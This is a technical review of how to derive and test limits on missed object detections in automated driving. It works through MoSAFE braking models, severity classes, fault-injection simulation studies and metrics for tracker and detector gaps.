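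Any notation that counts misses needs a point in the software where a missed object shows up as a missing entry. In driving systems built mainly from neural networks, the components may pass each other only learned numerical codes that people cannot read. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that their component patterns do not work there, because extracting a list of objects from such codes recovers only part of the information the next network uses. The behaviour pattern still applies, because it requires only a record of when the vehicle should have been braking and was not.

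## How is the limit for a particular vehicle derived?

Czarnecki and Kuwajima derive their limits with a procedure called MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors). SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, is the subject of ISO 21448. The engineer starts with a collision, identifies the braking errors that could cause it, and then works back through the planner and the tracker to the detector.

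### The vehicle without its sensors

The first model contains only the stopped car, the vehicle's motion and the intended braking policy, with no camera, lidar or detector. The engineer first checks that the policy is safe with perfect perception, because if the vehicle would still hit the car, no limit on the detector's errors could prevent the collision.

The engineer finds the errors worth studying by applying guide words such as "no", "less" and "more" to the intended behaviour. For braking, "no" gives an interruption, "less" gives braking that is too gentle, and "more" gives needless hard braking. A switch in the model replaces braking with acceleration in any chosen set of 0.1 s steps. Because of the theorem about merging interruptions, the engineer only has to examine single interruptions, which ordinary algebra can handle.

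The calculation that gave 1.97 s for the vehicle approaching at 15 m/s also works with letters in place of numbers:

shortest interruption that leads to contact = √( 2g(B − b) / ((a + b)(a + B)) )

Here g is the intended gap behind the stopped car, b is the normal braking, B is the maximum braking and a is the acceleration during a miss. The term B − b is the slack at the start of the approach. The formula ignores reaction delays and assumes that the vehicle does not reach its top speed during the miss. It reproduces the 1.97 s of Czarnecki and Kuwajima and the 0.48 s of Salay and colleagues.

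Two vehicles with the same detector can therefore need very different limits. If the first vehicle normally braked at 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², its limit would fall to 1.49 s, even with equally strong brakes, because it would start braking later and have less time to spare for missed detections.

### From impact speed to injury

An interruption slightly longer than 1.97 s causes a light bump, but a much longer one can be fatal. MoSAFE therefore sorts interruptions by the worst injury they could cause, using the four severity classes of ISO 26262. The table's injury descriptions follow *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). The speeds and durations come from Czarnecki and Kuwajima's published results for the approach at 15 m/s, and the last column converts the durations into frames at 10 Hz.

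| Class | Injuries | Impact speed | Total interruption that could cause it | Fewest frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | Up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 to 2.29 s | 19 |
| S1 | Light to moderate | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | 2.29 to 2.76 s | 23 |
| S2 | Severe or life-threatening, survival probable | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | 2.76 to 3.57 s | 28 |
| S3 | Life-threatening, survival uncertain | 10.3 to 15 m/s | 3.57 to 7.83 s | 36 |

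The longest duration, 7.83 s, is the time the vehicle takes to reach the car if it never brakes at all.

The speed bands come from crash statistics for belted front-seat occupants of a vehicle that runs into the back of another. These statistics relate injuries to the sudden change in the vehicle's speed, and the table treats that change as equal to the impact speed. This is nearly true if the vehicle hits a heavy lorry. If it hits a car of its own weight, its speed changes by only about half as much, so a collision at 10 m/s would belong in S0 rather than S2. The bands do not apply to people outside a vehicle, so a developer who replaces the stopped car with a pedestrian needs a different table.

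The boundary of the highest class also seems to be wrong. For impacts above about 5.2 m/s, the shortest interruption is one that lasts until the vehicle hits the car. The vehicle is then travelling at v when the interruption begins, v²/2 + 5 metres from the car, and accelerates at 1 m/s² until it hits the car at speed u. This gives

v² = u²/2 − 5, and a duration of u − v

For u = 7.8 m/s the result is 2.76 s, as published. For u = 10.3 m/s it is 3.37 s, so the published 3.57 s is probably a misprint.

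The error affects the limit in frames, which the paper also states inconsistently. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rule out an S3 collision for fewer than 36 missed frames in one place and fewer than 35 in another. The first number follows from their table. By the formula, both limits are too high. If the detector misses the car in 34 consecutive frames, starting when the vehicle has slowed to 7.0 m/s, the collision happens at 10.4 m/s, which is already S3.

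The limit that rules out every collision is unaffected. In this model, fewer than 19 missed frames out of 150 cannot cause a collision. The limit is slightly stricter than necessary, since the vehicle can still just avoid a collision with 19.

### Backwards to the detector

So far, the limit applies to braking. A second, more detailed model adds the sensor, detector, tracker and speed measurement, as well as conditions that affect what the sensor receives, such as fog or the colour of the stopped car.

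At each component, the engineer asks which input sequences would make it produce the bad output. Computer scientists call the complete set of these sequences the weakest precondition of that output, because it is the least restrictive condition that guarantees it. Programmers usually look for the inputs that guarantee a correct result, but an engineer using MoSAFE looks for those that guarantee a hazardous one.

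The planner does not change the limit, because each frame in which the tracker's output lacks the car causes exactly one step without braking. The weakest precondition of 19 or more steps without braking is therefore 19 or more frames without the car.

The tracker is harder to analyze because it bridges some misses and not others. Whether a series of misses produces 19 empty frames in the tracker's output depends on how long each run of misses is and whether the tracker is already following the car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima replace the exact set of such series with a larger, simpler one, based on two observations. Their model of the tracker can fill gaps but never creates them, so 19 empty frames in its output require at least 19 misses by the detector. And if the detector misses the car from the first frame, the tracker has nothing to continue and passes on every miss. The limit for the detector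 is therefore also fewer than 19 misses in 150 frames.

This criterion deliberately ignores nearly everything the tracker does. A detector that misses every seventh frame fails because it misses the car 21 times in 150 frames, even though a tracker with the nine-frame rule would bridge every gap. The supplier would then have to improve a detector that this vehicle could already use safely.

An engineer can allow more missed frames by assuming that the tracker is already following the car before braking is due. Czarnecki and Kuwajima did this for their research vehicle, after setting the model's braking rates, delays and other values to match it. The model's limit was seven missed frames without an existing track and 7 + 9 = 16 with one. The higher limit was still cautious, because the simulated vehicle avoided a collision with up to 23 missed frames.

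The simplification is safe only if the tracker never creates gaps, and trackers that wait to confirm a new object do create them. Suppose a tracker drops a car after nine consecutive misses and reports it again only after three consecutive detections. Near the worst point of the approach, the detector misses the car in nine consecutive frames, then repeats a pattern of two detections and one miss six times, and then detects the car in every frame. The car is absent from the tracker's output for 21 frames, or 2.1 s, which is long enough to cause a collision, although the detector missed it in only 15 frames. For a tracker like this, the engineer also has to model the confirmation rule, and the limit on the detector has to be lower than 19.

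Software may eventually do this step more precisely. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates a perception network from the rest of the system. The method checks that the rest is safe when perception is perfect, then automatically computes the weakest assumption about the network's output that keeps the system safe. This assumption rejects only output sequences that could make the system unsafe, so it would not penalise the detector that misses every seventh frame. It can also be used to monitor the network on the road, or as a specification for training and testing it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also want such tools, but they expect exact preconditions to become so complicated that engineers will sometimes prefer cruder ones they can read.

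### From a count to a permitted rate

No developer can promise that a detector will never miss a car 19 times in one approach. The finished requirement therefore also needs a permitted rate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima split the probability of a crash into three factors:

P(crash) = P(crash, given the pattern and the scenario) × P(pattern, given the scenario) × P(scenario)

The third factor comes from driving records. The first is difficult to estimate, so it is cautiously set to 1, following Salay and colleagues. If the manufacturer accepts one such crash in 100 million kilometres and the vehicle approaches a stopped car once per kilometre, at most one approach in 100 million may contain the pattern.

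The developer next divides the approaches by weather, type of vehicle, road layout and similar conditions, and measures a rate for each. Czarnecki and Kuwajima depart from ISO 21448, which asks developers to identify the conditions that trigger hazardous errors. They doubt that this is always possible. A detector may miss a car because of something in the background, or because of noise that nobody can describe, and proving the cause would require a second image that differs only in that one thing. They argue that measured rates are enough to show that the risk is low. That seems right for the safety argument, but a developer who knows only the rate has little idea what to repair.

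### Other routes to a requirement

A derivation can also run from a permitted probability to a count. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Speed, reaction time and braking leave time for 12 images of the sign. A fault tree, which traces how component failures combine into a failure of the whole system, allows the software to overlook the sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Pai requires six detections to confirm a sign, so the software fails if it misses the sign in seven or more images. If it misses each image independently with probability p, that happens with probability

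Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

For p = 0.1 this is about 0.5 in 10,000, and it reaches the permitted 2 in 10,000 at p = 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 10% per image.

Developers already measure this sort of number, but the result depends heavily on misses being independent from one image to the next. If the detector misses one sign in ten in every image and never misses the other nine, its miss rate is still 10%, but the warning fails in 10% of operations, 500 times the permitted rate. The limit of 19 misses in 150 frames comes from the vehicle's motion, so it holds however the misses cluster. Clustering matters only when the developer estimates how often misses will exceed the limit.

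*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) also starts from a permitted risk at the vehicle level, and uses it to choose a confidence threshold for a lidar detector. The threshold limits how many wrong detections the vehicle accepts but not how many objects it misses. Missed objects can be more dangerous, so the study also calls for a minimum share of the labelled cars that must reach the planner. Because this second target is a share, it again leaves out timing. The study also tested whether a target set under one condition still held under another. Counting single frames gave a clear answer in most tests, but counting whole recordings gave one in almost none. Frames from the same recording resemble each other, so a thousand of them are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate encounters.

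Abbaspour and colleagues follow the steps of ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles. Their example is software that decides whether a car is on a road where its driver may let go of the wheel. The software must be right at least 99% of the time, and the vehicle must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if confidence drops below 0.80. They offer these values as a proof of concept. If testing shows too much risk, the developer tightens them, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This method needs no model of the vehicle's motion, but the developer learns only from the tests whether the first value was sensible.

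Mori's (2024) Darmstadt dissertation, *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving*, examines which kinds of object a detector has to tell apart, which objects near the vehicle are relevant, and which of their attributes it has to measure. MoSAFE assumes these questions are settled. Mori approaches them through legal requirements, safety and human perception, and treats relevance separately for different driving scenarios. The relevant object is obvious when there is one stopped car in the lane, but at a busy junction somebody has to decide which objects matter before counting missed detections.

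### Where the models run out

A MoSAFE limit is only as reliable as the models used to derive it. If the manufacturer changes the braking policy, the gap or the tracker's nine-frame rule, an engineer has to update the models and derive the limit again. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept this extra work, but reply that simple equations of motion have been enough for a wide range of scenarios, and that a model reduces testing because the simulator only needs to run the worst cases.

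The main alternative is to search for collisions by running the complete software in a simulator. This includes every detail of the real program and requires no model of it. But the search can miss collisions, whereas the algebra covers every sequence of interruptions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend using both, relying on simulation where the decision rules become too complicated to analyse.

They applied the method to six scenarios, including one in which the vehicle fails to yield at a junction with stop signs, but left steering and errors in sideways movement to future research. They expect that extreme evasive manoeuvres will have no neat formula and will need simulation. The theorem about merging interruptions would also need a new proof, because a vehicle that drifts sideways for a moment may end up in a different lane with different traffic, and a correction of equal size does not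 necessarily return it to the same situation.

Several errors can also occur at once. The vehicle may miss the car and underestimate its own speed, for example. Czarnecki and Kuwajima handle this with a fault tree. If a is the probability of a hazardous series of misses and b that of a hazardous speed error, and the two are independent, the probability of at least one is

a + b − ab

If each probability is 1 in 10,000 and the two events are independent, both occur together in 1 of 100 million cases, so the last term is negligible and the developer can set the two limits separately. This shortcut works for a camera and a wheel sensor, whose failures have few common causes. The developer needs a joint limit for a camera and a lidar in the same fog, because the fog can impair both.

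### Networks without a list of objects

If one large network turns images into a driving path, the engineer can still limit braking interruptions but cannot translate that limit into a number of missed frames, because the network produces no list of objects to check. Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave this problem open, but work from 2025 and 2026 offers several partial answers.

Developers can keep their limits at the vehicle level. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before releasing new software or entering a new area. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) breaks a safety argument into smaller claims and uses an end-to-end vehicle as its case study. Vehicle-level limits work with any design, but they are expensive to test because a braking interruption shows up only when the whole vehicle drives,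 on the road or in a simulator, whereas a supplier can check a detector on recordings overnight.

A network can also produce a list of objects on the side. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its driving model as a whole and lets learned codes pass between its parts, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses these to check the system's correctness and safety during driving. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a similar mixture and expects the present way of approving components one by one to reach its limits. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. (Waymo competes with the companies that do so.)

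A limit on misses in such a list is meaningful only to the extent that the driving depends on the list. If the planner works from the learned codes instead, it may brake for a car that is missing from the list or ignore one that is on it, so nineteen missing entries would not show whether there was an interruption. The limit becomes meaningful again if a separate safety function reads the list and can apply the brakes itself.

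A third possibility is to read the information from the network's internal codes. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained a small classifier on the internal codes of VAD, an end-to-end planner, to predict when its planned path would stray more than 2 m on average from a human driver's. It scored 0.868 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the vehicle's own motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal codes did not measurably improve it. Both classifiers scored only about 0.70 at predicting plans that passed within 1 m of another road user, which more closely resemble the danger of a missed object. These were open-loop tests, so they do not show whether the vehicle would have recovered. *TRIM* applies a similar idea to ordinary lidar detectors, using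 statistics of their internal activity over several frames to look for signs of a missed object.

Reading out a prediction helps set limits only if the prediction affects the driving. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing what three driving models internally predicted about a nearby vehicle. The planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases for one model, 37 of 58 for another and 40 of 64 for the third. The predictions can therefore affect the plan, but in more than a third of the cases the plan stayed the same, and a limit on prediction errors would have been irrelevant.

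In two of the models, the vehicle involved in a collision stood out internally only in the last second before impact, which Jeon and colleagues consider too late to avoid the collision. The models received the positions of other vehicles as data rather than camera images, so this delay arose after detection, and a detector that always stayed within its limit would not have prevented it.

The whole MoSAFE derivation depends on the assumption that a vehicle that misses a car behaves as it would on an empty road, and that its behaviour on an empty road is known. Another result from Jeon and colleagues undermines this assumption. When they removed all the other vehicles from their simulated scenes, the models drove worse and left the road more often, although the task had become easier. Developers cannot calculate in advance how a missed car will affect the braking of such a model, so they have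 to find out by experiment.

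## What happens when misses of known length are put into driving software?

In these experiments, called fault injection, engineers run driving software in a simulator, change one piece of the software's data, such as the list of detected objects, and record whether the vehicle still stops in time. The tests are closed-loop, so later braking can still make up for an error.

### A predicted limit and a measured one

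Czarnecki and Kuwajima had derived a limit of 16 consecutive missed frames for their research vehicle approaching a stationary car, and they checked it in simulations published in April 2024. The simulated vehicle ran WISE-ADS, a complete driving system with a lidar detector, a tracker, a rule-based planner and separate speed and steering controllers. The simulator modelled the motion of a 2015 Lincoln MKZ in detail, and track tests had shown that the real car braked in much the same way.

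Czarnecki and Kuwajima intercepted the messages between the detector and the tracker and deleted the stationary car from consecutive frames, starting at the moment their model had identified as the worst. They ran 100 simulations for each length from 23 to 27 frames. The vehicle never hit the car after 23 missed frames, but it hit the car in 17% of the simulations after 24 and in all of them after 27.

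The vehicle therefore tolerated seven more missed frames than predicted. The tracker bridges nine missed frames in either case, so the car could be absent from the planner's input for 14 frames instead of the predicted seven. Czarnecki and Kuwajima attribute most of the difference to the model's cautious assumption that the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can while the car is missing. In the simulator, it accelerated less.

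The case study by Salay and colleagues suggests that this assumption could account for a factor of two. An undisturbed stop takes about 56 frames in both studies. The case study's limit of 0.48 s assumes full acceleration during a miss, but the same formula gives 1.09 s if the vehicle only holds its speed. A vehicle that has been braking must release the brakes before speeding up, so it may gain very little speed in a gap of about a second.

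A limit that is too strict doesn't endanger anyone, but raising it to 23 frames would be risky. None of the 100 simulations with 23 missed frames ended in a collision, but the true collision rate could still be as high as 3%. With just four more missed frames, or 0.4 s, the vehicle crashed every time, so slightly weaker brakes might make a safe gap dangerous.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that a developer can control the risk by limiting how often the detector misses the car in 24 or more of the 56 frames, whether or not the misses are consecutive. They simulated only consecutive misses and relied on their theorem about merging interruptions to cover non-consecutive ones, so they needed only 500 simulations, which took 7.5 hours on a desktop computer. They expect that a search with random series of misses would have taken orders of magnitude more. This shortcut works only if the tracker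 never creates gaps of its own.

### Long gaps, flicker and lost tracks

In 2020, Piazzoni and colleagues tested scattered misses as well as long ones in version 3.5 of the Apollo driving software. They replaced its perception with the simulator's own list of objects and removed a vehicle from it at certain times. No tracker ran between the list and the planner, so every miss reached the planner. The simulated vehicle approached another from behind on a straight road and followed it to a red light. The vehicle ahead averaged 7, 10 or 15 m/s, and they ran every setting at least 30 times.

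Piazzoni and colleagues used a two-state Markov chain to determine when the vehicle ahead disappeared. At every step the vehicle is either "detected" or "missed", and the probability of switching depends only on the current state. They varied the share of time in which the vehicle was detected and the average time between switches, which went up to 10 s. A share of 50% can therefore describe a vehicle that flickers several times a second or one that disappears for an average of ten seconds at a time.

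Collisions did not become rarer as the detection share rose above about 75%, and the length of the longest gap mattered much more than the detection share. Piazzoni and colleagues read both results from plots of individual runs, where the two effects overlap because a run with few detections is also more likely to contain a long gap. The 75% figure is specific to this software and scenario, so it is not suitable as a general target.

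Flickering detections can disrupt driving without causing a collision. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, published in December 2025, detections that alternated from frame to frame made the vehicle switch repeatedly between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs, and in 61.2% of runs where another vehicle cut in ahead. A driver following such a vehicle would have trouble keeping a steady distance.

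*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) compared brief errors with lasting ones on a much larger scale. The study first appeared in October 2025, and its November 2026 version covers 18,356 simulations, 8,695 of them without injected errors. The vehicle has to cross a one-way street on which five other cars, travelling at up to 54 km/h, have the right of way. A simple controller predicts when the junction will be free and adjusts the vehicle's speed to arrive in the middle of that period. The researchers altered the controller's information in six ways, such as hiding one of the crossing cars, adding a car that did not exist, or delaying all the data.

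Hiding a car had the largest effect, multiplying the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without) by 5.20. The published figures imply a collision in about 1.3% of the undisturbed runs and about 6% of those in the hidden-car group. When the researchers hid or duplicated the first car to reach the junction, the odds rose about sixfold, but when they did the same to the third car, the odds fell to about a quarter of the normal value. They attributed this difference to the particular layout and timing of the traffic.

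Injected errors either lasted for the whole run or were intermittent. The software applied intermittent errors at random, independently in each 14.5-millisecond cycle. At the highest probability setting, 50%, an error lasted two cycles on average, or 0.03 s. Across all six error types, intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.34, and errors that lasted the whole run multiplied them by 3.86.

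The real difference between lasting and intermittent errors is probably much larger. For lasting errors, the probability setting, which ranged from 1% to 50%, determined whether a run contained an error, so on average only about 18% of these runs did. If the rest went like undisturbed runs, about 20% of the runs that contained a lasting error ended in a collision. About 3% of runs with intermittent errors did.

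Settings of 1% and 5% did not significantly change the odds of a collision, but for the same reason, this means little. At 1%, only one in a hundred runs in the lasting group would have contained an error. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors actually occurred.

The other result, on the smallest distance between the vehicle and the crossing cars, has a more serious problem. This distance averaged 8.62 m in undisturbed runs and was 1.73 m shorter in the group with lasting errors. If only 18% of that group contained an error, the distance in those runs would have had to shrink by about 9.5 m on average, which is more than the entire 8.62 m. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results don't show the same problem, since the odds of a collision at 1% and 5% were no higher than without any errors.

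In some situations, other error patterns are worse than long gaps. In another test by Piazzoni and colleagues, designed to imitate the crash in Tempe, a pedestrian crosses the road away from a crossing. The software detects the pedestrian in every frame, but in each frame there is a set probability that it loses the existing track and treats the pedestrian as a new object. The vehicle became less safe as this probability rose. As the probability approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict that the pedestrian would cross the vehicle's path and did not brake.

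With a loss probability of one half, a track survives five frames only 3% of the time. Frequent losses therefore keep the software from building a velocity history, while a rare loss leaves it time to rebuild one. When the vehicle ahead is already in the lane, as in the vehicle-following test, the software can tell from its position alone that it needs to brake. The detector in the pedestrian test never misses anything, so it would satisfy any limit on missed detections.

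Piazzoni and colleagues also tested position errors of up to 12% in distance and 1.5° in direction, which hardly affected safety. The test with a pedestrian standing in the road can't show that such errors are harmless, because Apollo failed it even with perfect data. Without an error-free run for comparison, one could easily have blamed perception for a weakness in the planner.

### When a single frame is enough

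Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for errors that are dangerous on their own. Their tool, DriveFI, injects many kinds of computing faults, such as flipping a bit in a graphics processor or setting one output of the driving software to a wrong value like full throttle. Only some of these faults amount to a miss, such as changing an obstacle's class to "disappear". The researchers tested NVIDIA's DriveAV and Apollo 3.0, and counted a hazard whenever the vehicle came within 1 m of the obstacle ahead or strayed 0.8 m from the middle of its lane.

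In several weeks of testing, 5,000 random faults caused no hazards. Jha and colleagues say this was because new sensor data soon replaced wrong results, filters in the software smoothed out sudden changes, and most scenes had nothing nearby to hit.

They then searched systematically for dangerous faults, using a statistical model of the driving software, a Bayesian network, trained to predict how each fault would change the vehicle's speed and position one step later. From these predictions they calculated the safety margin, the distance the vehicle can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. The search selected every fault that would turn a positive margin negative. It found 561 such faults in three Apollo scenarios in less than four hours. In simulation, 460 of them caused a hazard, all within 68 of the 7,200 scenes, where a scene is one camera frame.

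The search considered 41 types of fault in each scene, or 295,200 combinations, so roughly one in 640 was hazardous. At that rate, even 5,000 random faults of these types would have produced only about eight hazards. Many of the random faults tested were flipped bits in the processor, and fewer than 2% of those changed a command to the vehicle. The absence of hazards in the random tests is therefore weak evidence of safety.

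Few of the selected faults were misses. The largest group, 24%, changed the throttle command, while 15% changed the class of an obstacle, which includes making it disappear. But the timing of the dangerous faults fits the theory of misses well. In one scenario, the search selected faults that removed or misclassified a pedestrian in the scenes where the software first registered the pedestrian, and faults that made the vehicle accelerate in the scenes where it then began to brake. In a scenario where all other traffic was in a different lane, the search found no dangerous fault.

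In tests by Jha and colleagues, making an obstacle disappear for one randomly chosen frame never caused a hazard. Their untargeted tests produced hazards only when faults lasted at least 10 consecutive frames, or 1.3 s, as the software received new data 7.5 times a second. In one test with DriveAV, they corrupted the throttle command for 30 frames (4 s), and the vehicle later braked enough to cancel out the extra speed. In a test with Apollo, a throttle fault of the same length came too late in the approach for the vehicle to stop in time.

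Earlier work on openpilot, open-source driver assistance software for ordinary cars, also found that targeted faults cause more hazards than random ones. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, first worked out when a wrong command would be dangerous, such as accelerating when less than two to three seconds behind a slower vehicle. They then injected faulty sensor data only in those situations. In one run, faulty radar data cut the braking short and then made the vehicle accelerate into the car ahead, the same sequence as in the stopped-car model.

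The moment of first detection also decided the outcome in *CARE* (2026), a study of lidars that can scan only part of the scene in each frame. In its simulations, a pedestrian darts out from behind a parked vehicle. When a camera helped choose where the lidar scanned, the software detected the pedestrian at about 15 m and braked in every run. When earlier lidar detections guided the scan instead, the software detected the pedestrian at 11.9 m and braked in three of five runs. Making the camera miss up to 40% of objects and delaying its data by two frames did not change the ranking of the methods. None of the 245 runs ended in a collision, so the study doesn't show how many misses would cause one.

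### Why the tolerated durations differ

The WISE-ADS vehicle always stopped after a gap of 2.3 s. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision when the vehicle ahead vanished for more than 0.4 s. Without injected errors, the same software had driven each of six scenarios 120 times, with no collisions on the highway. (The number of highway runs with errors must have been different, since 27.3% of 120 is not a whole number.)

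Much of this difference comes from slack. The WISE-ADS vehicle was already braking for a car that it had detected from far away. The highway vehicle used an emergency brake that came on only when the time to collision fell below 1.2 s, and in undisturbed runs it never braked harder than 6 m/s². If it is closing on the vehicle ahead at a speed u, it needs u²/12 metres to match that vehicle's speed, a distance that it would cover in u/12 seconds without braking. The longest delay it can make up for is therefore

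1.2 − u/12 seconds

This assumes that the brakes respond at once and the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed. The longest tolerable delay is 0.78 s at a closing speed of 5 m/s and 0.37 s at 10 m/s. Above 14.4 m/s, no delay is tolerable. The study's average delay of 0.6 s is too long for any closing speed above 7.2 m/s, which may be why only some runs ended in a collision. The published rate covers all gaps longer than 0.4 s, so 0.4 s isn't a measured threshold.

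The tracker is another part of the explanation. In WISE-ADS, it bridged the first nine missed frames while the vehicle kept braking. On the highway, the controller had to start over when the missed vehicle reappeared. Apollo had no tracker in the 2020 tests.

Other software can also compensate for a miss. DriveAV was less vulnerable than Apollo to disappearing obstacles. Jha and colleagues attribute this partly to a separate neural network that identifies free road surface. An object the detector misses still occupies part of the road, so this network can keep the vehicle from driving into it.

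Changing the controller can reduce collisions even when detection does not improve. In the highway study, adding a rule that slows the vehicle when its detections become unstable cut collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs, though journeys took 6.8% longer. The detector missed just as much as before, but the vehicle had a larger safety margin when it did.

The table lists what stood between the injected error and the vehicle's response in some of these tests.

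| Software and situation | Injected error | What could bridge it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISE-ADS, approaching a stopped car | Gap of 2.3 s | A tracker, for nine frames | No collision in 100 runs |
| WISE-ADS, approaching a stopped car | Gap of 2.7 s | A tracker, for nine frames | Collision in all 100 runs |
| Rule-based controller, following on a highway | Gap of more than 0.4 s | Little, since the returning vehicle counts as new | Collision in 27.3% of runs |
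| Apollo 3.0, pedestrian just detected | One wrong frame, 0.13 s | Little, since tracking has only just begun | Hazard in some scenes |
| Simple controller, crossing a junction | One car hidden, briefly or throughout | Nothing | Odds of a collision 5.2 times higher |

The same error can also have very different effects within one scenario. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), a stopped vehicle slightly blocks the lane, but the perception output places it just outside. The vehicle is still in the object list, but for the planner this is much like a miss. In four of ten road layouts, the automated vehicle braked late, with less than 1.5 s left before a collision instead of 2.6 s. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h when it was 0.1 s, or about 60 cm, from contact.

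### What simulation leaves unproved

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the timing of the misses or left it to a random number generator. A real detector's misses may cluster in situations where the vehicle has little safety margin. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) made the errors more realistic by fitting their error model to the output of Apollo's perception on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They then used the model to compare a camera, a lidar and both together in three simulated urban scenarios. Such a model can only reproduce the kinds of misses that occur in the recordings, which may not include the rarest and most dangerous ones.

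Another option is to run a real detector on simulated images, so that the detector produces the misses itself. *Check Your Blind Spots* did this on 155 routes, with three random variations of each, and counted how often the vehicle should have braked and did not. In its simulator, the brakes respond in the same step in which the camera takes the image, so the vehicle has no reaction delay. The paper presents its results as a description of braking behaviour and makes no claim about driving safety. Simulated images may also differ from real ones in ways that affect a detector. Piazzoni and colleagues cite work in which detectors trained on one kind performed poorly on the other.

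Hard braking also looks harmless in a simulation with no traffic behind the vehicle, as in all six of Jha and colleagues' scenarios. On a busy road, some of the errors they counted as harmless might have caused a rear-end collision.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's simulator reproduced how the real Lincoln braked, but they compared 23 and 24 missed frames only in simulation. Even a small difference between the simulator and the car could change the outcome, because one extra missed frame was enough to produce the first collisions. The tests of Apollo and openpilot date from 2018 to 2020, so they are weak evidence of how long a gap current software can tolerate.

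For some newer systems, the number of missed frames may be the wrong thing to measure. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested driving models that combine vision, language and driving in one neural network. The researchers placed a stationary vehicle in the path of such a model in 24 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. The model drove 18 of the scenes without a collision when the obstacle was absent, but crashed in 13 of those 18 when it was present, even though it could replan repeatedly as it approached. The researchers trace the failure to the link between perception and action. The model had registered the obstacle and still did not brake for it, so a limit on missed detections would not have prevented these collisions.

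## Which metrics separate hazardous misses from harmless ones?

The metrics that best separate hazardous misses from harmless ones calculate how hard a miss would force the vehicle to brake. But they require a test in which the vehicle reacts to its detector's output. Researchers compute most published metrics on recordings, in which the vehicle doesn't react to that output.

Two of the two-second detection gaps (20 frames each) from the 15 m/s approach to a stopped car make a simple test for any metric. The early gap begins when braking is due and only raises the required braking from 1 m/s² to 1.36 m/s². The late gap begins when the vehicle is moving at 2.57 m/s, 8.3 m from the car, and leads to a collision at 1.5 m/s. A useful metric should give the late gap a clearly worse score.

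### How long an object is missing

*nuScenes* (2019), which introduced the dataset of that name, defines two durations for judging trackers. Track initialization duration is the time from the start of an object's track to its first detection. Longest gap duration is the longest time the object goes undetected during the track. If the tracker never detects the object, both equal the full duration of the track. The paper adds these metrics because many short interruptions may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds.

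The benchmark averages both durations over all tracks, which can hide dangerous misses. Suppose one tracker loses a single car out of 100 for 3 s and never loses the others. Its average longest gap is 0.03 s. A second tracker loses every car once for 0.1 s, so its average is worse, even though most automated vehicles could compensate for gaps that short.

Short detection gaps can also go uncounted. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, notes that nuScenes evaluates trackers on only two frames a second. A gap of almost 0.5 s can fall between those frames, and Salay and colleagues' vehicle can crash after 0.48 s without braking. Hoss also accepts that an evaluator may deliberately ignore a single missed frame if frames arrive so often that one makes no difference to the driving. Under that rule, a detector that misses every fifth frame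 is scored as having no misses, which is fair only if braking resumes immediately after each miss.

*Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) replaces the single average with a curve. For gaps of at least a given duration, the curve shows the share through which the tracker keeps reporting the same object in an acceptable position. An engineer can read the curve at the duration a particular vehicle tolerates. A separate test checks whether the tracker gives a returning object its old identity, and with it the object's velocity history.

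Work on video detection concentrates on the delay between an object's appearance and its first detection. *CaTDet* (2018) counts this delay in frames, because a system can't respond to an object until it is detected. A detector could shorten the delay by reporting almost anything as an object, so the paper compares detectors only at equal precision, the share of reported objects that are real. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, measured the average delay of a wide range of detectors. Most methods greatly increased the delay but hardly changed average precision, the usual detection score.

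A half-second delay in detection matters little for a car that comes into view 200 m ahead, but a great deal for a pedestrian 15 m ahead. *Perception Characteristics Distance* expresses performance as the farthest distance at which a system reliably detects an object, and reports measurements from a test road in rain and dry weather, by day and by night. An engineer can compare this distance directly with the distance a vehicle needs for braking, which is 117.5 m for normal braking in the 15 m/s example, including the 5 m gap.

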